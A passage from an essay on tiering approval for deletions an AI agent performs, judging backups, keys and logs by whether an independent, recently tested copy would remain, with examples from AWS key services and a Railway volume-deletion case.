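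Sometimes the company has to destroy every copy of some data. It may have promised a client that it would delete confidential files at the end of a project, or it may have to erase a former customer's personal data, including from its backups. In these cases, the deletion is meant to be irreversible. Purge protection can get in the way, because it prevents anyone from destroying a protected key early, even for a good reason.

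Safeguards that block ordinary work also encourage people to look for ways around them. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway customer had deleted a volume on purpose, but it still counted towards the storage limit, so the customer could not install a replacement. The customer asked whether there was any way to force the deletion.

For routine expiry and required erasure, a person can approve the retention schedule once instead of approving each deletion. The agent could then delete whatever the schedule covers, but any change to the schedule would need new approval. This borrows from the authorisation view and keeps 429 harmless requests out of the highest tier.

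### Rating a deletion by the copy that remains

Deleting a backup deserves the highest tier only when no independent, tested copy would remain. Otherwise, it is routine maintenance.

Two copies are independent if no single command, credential or fault can destroy both. Suppose each of two backups has a 10% chance of failing to load. If the causes are unrelated, both fail only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If one faulty program made both, they may fail together 10% of the time, which is no safer than having one backup.

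AWS's general key service lets a customer who deletes a replica key by mistake recreate it from the primary key. In its payment key service, however, deleting the primary key automatically deletes its replicas, so the replicas offer no protection against that command.

"Tested" means that someone has loaded the copy and found the data complete, and did so recently enough for the result to be useful. The principal also needs the right to load the copy.

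| Action | What would remain | Suggested tier |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a week-old daily backup | Newer backups in another account, tested last month | Low |
| Deleting a replica key in AWS's general service | The primary key | Low, if no system needs the replica meanwhile |
| Deleting a backup when the only other copy is untested | A copy that may not load | High, until someone tests it |
| Deleting a volume that also holds its backups | At best, a copy that only the provider can load | Highest |
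| Deleting the only key to an archive | Nothing readable | Highest, unless the aim is to erase the archive |

This rule requires facts that many companies don't have. If nobody knows whether another copy works, the cautious assumption is that it doesn't, which brings back the strict rule and its needless prompts. The company can avoid those prompts by testing a backup, which it should do anyway. The check also has to happen at the moment of deletion. If two agents delete the last two copies at the same time, each may find that the other copy still exists, and the company ends up with none.

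Most of the other means of recovery fit the same rule. Closing one administrator's account is routine if a second administrator has recently logged in, and clearing a log is routine if a complete copy exists on a system that the agent cannot change. Emergency stops are an exception, because a second button across the room may work but be out of reach of someone whose sleeve is caught in the machine. Disabling a stop should stay in the highest tier whenever anyone could be near the machine, no matter how many other stops there are.
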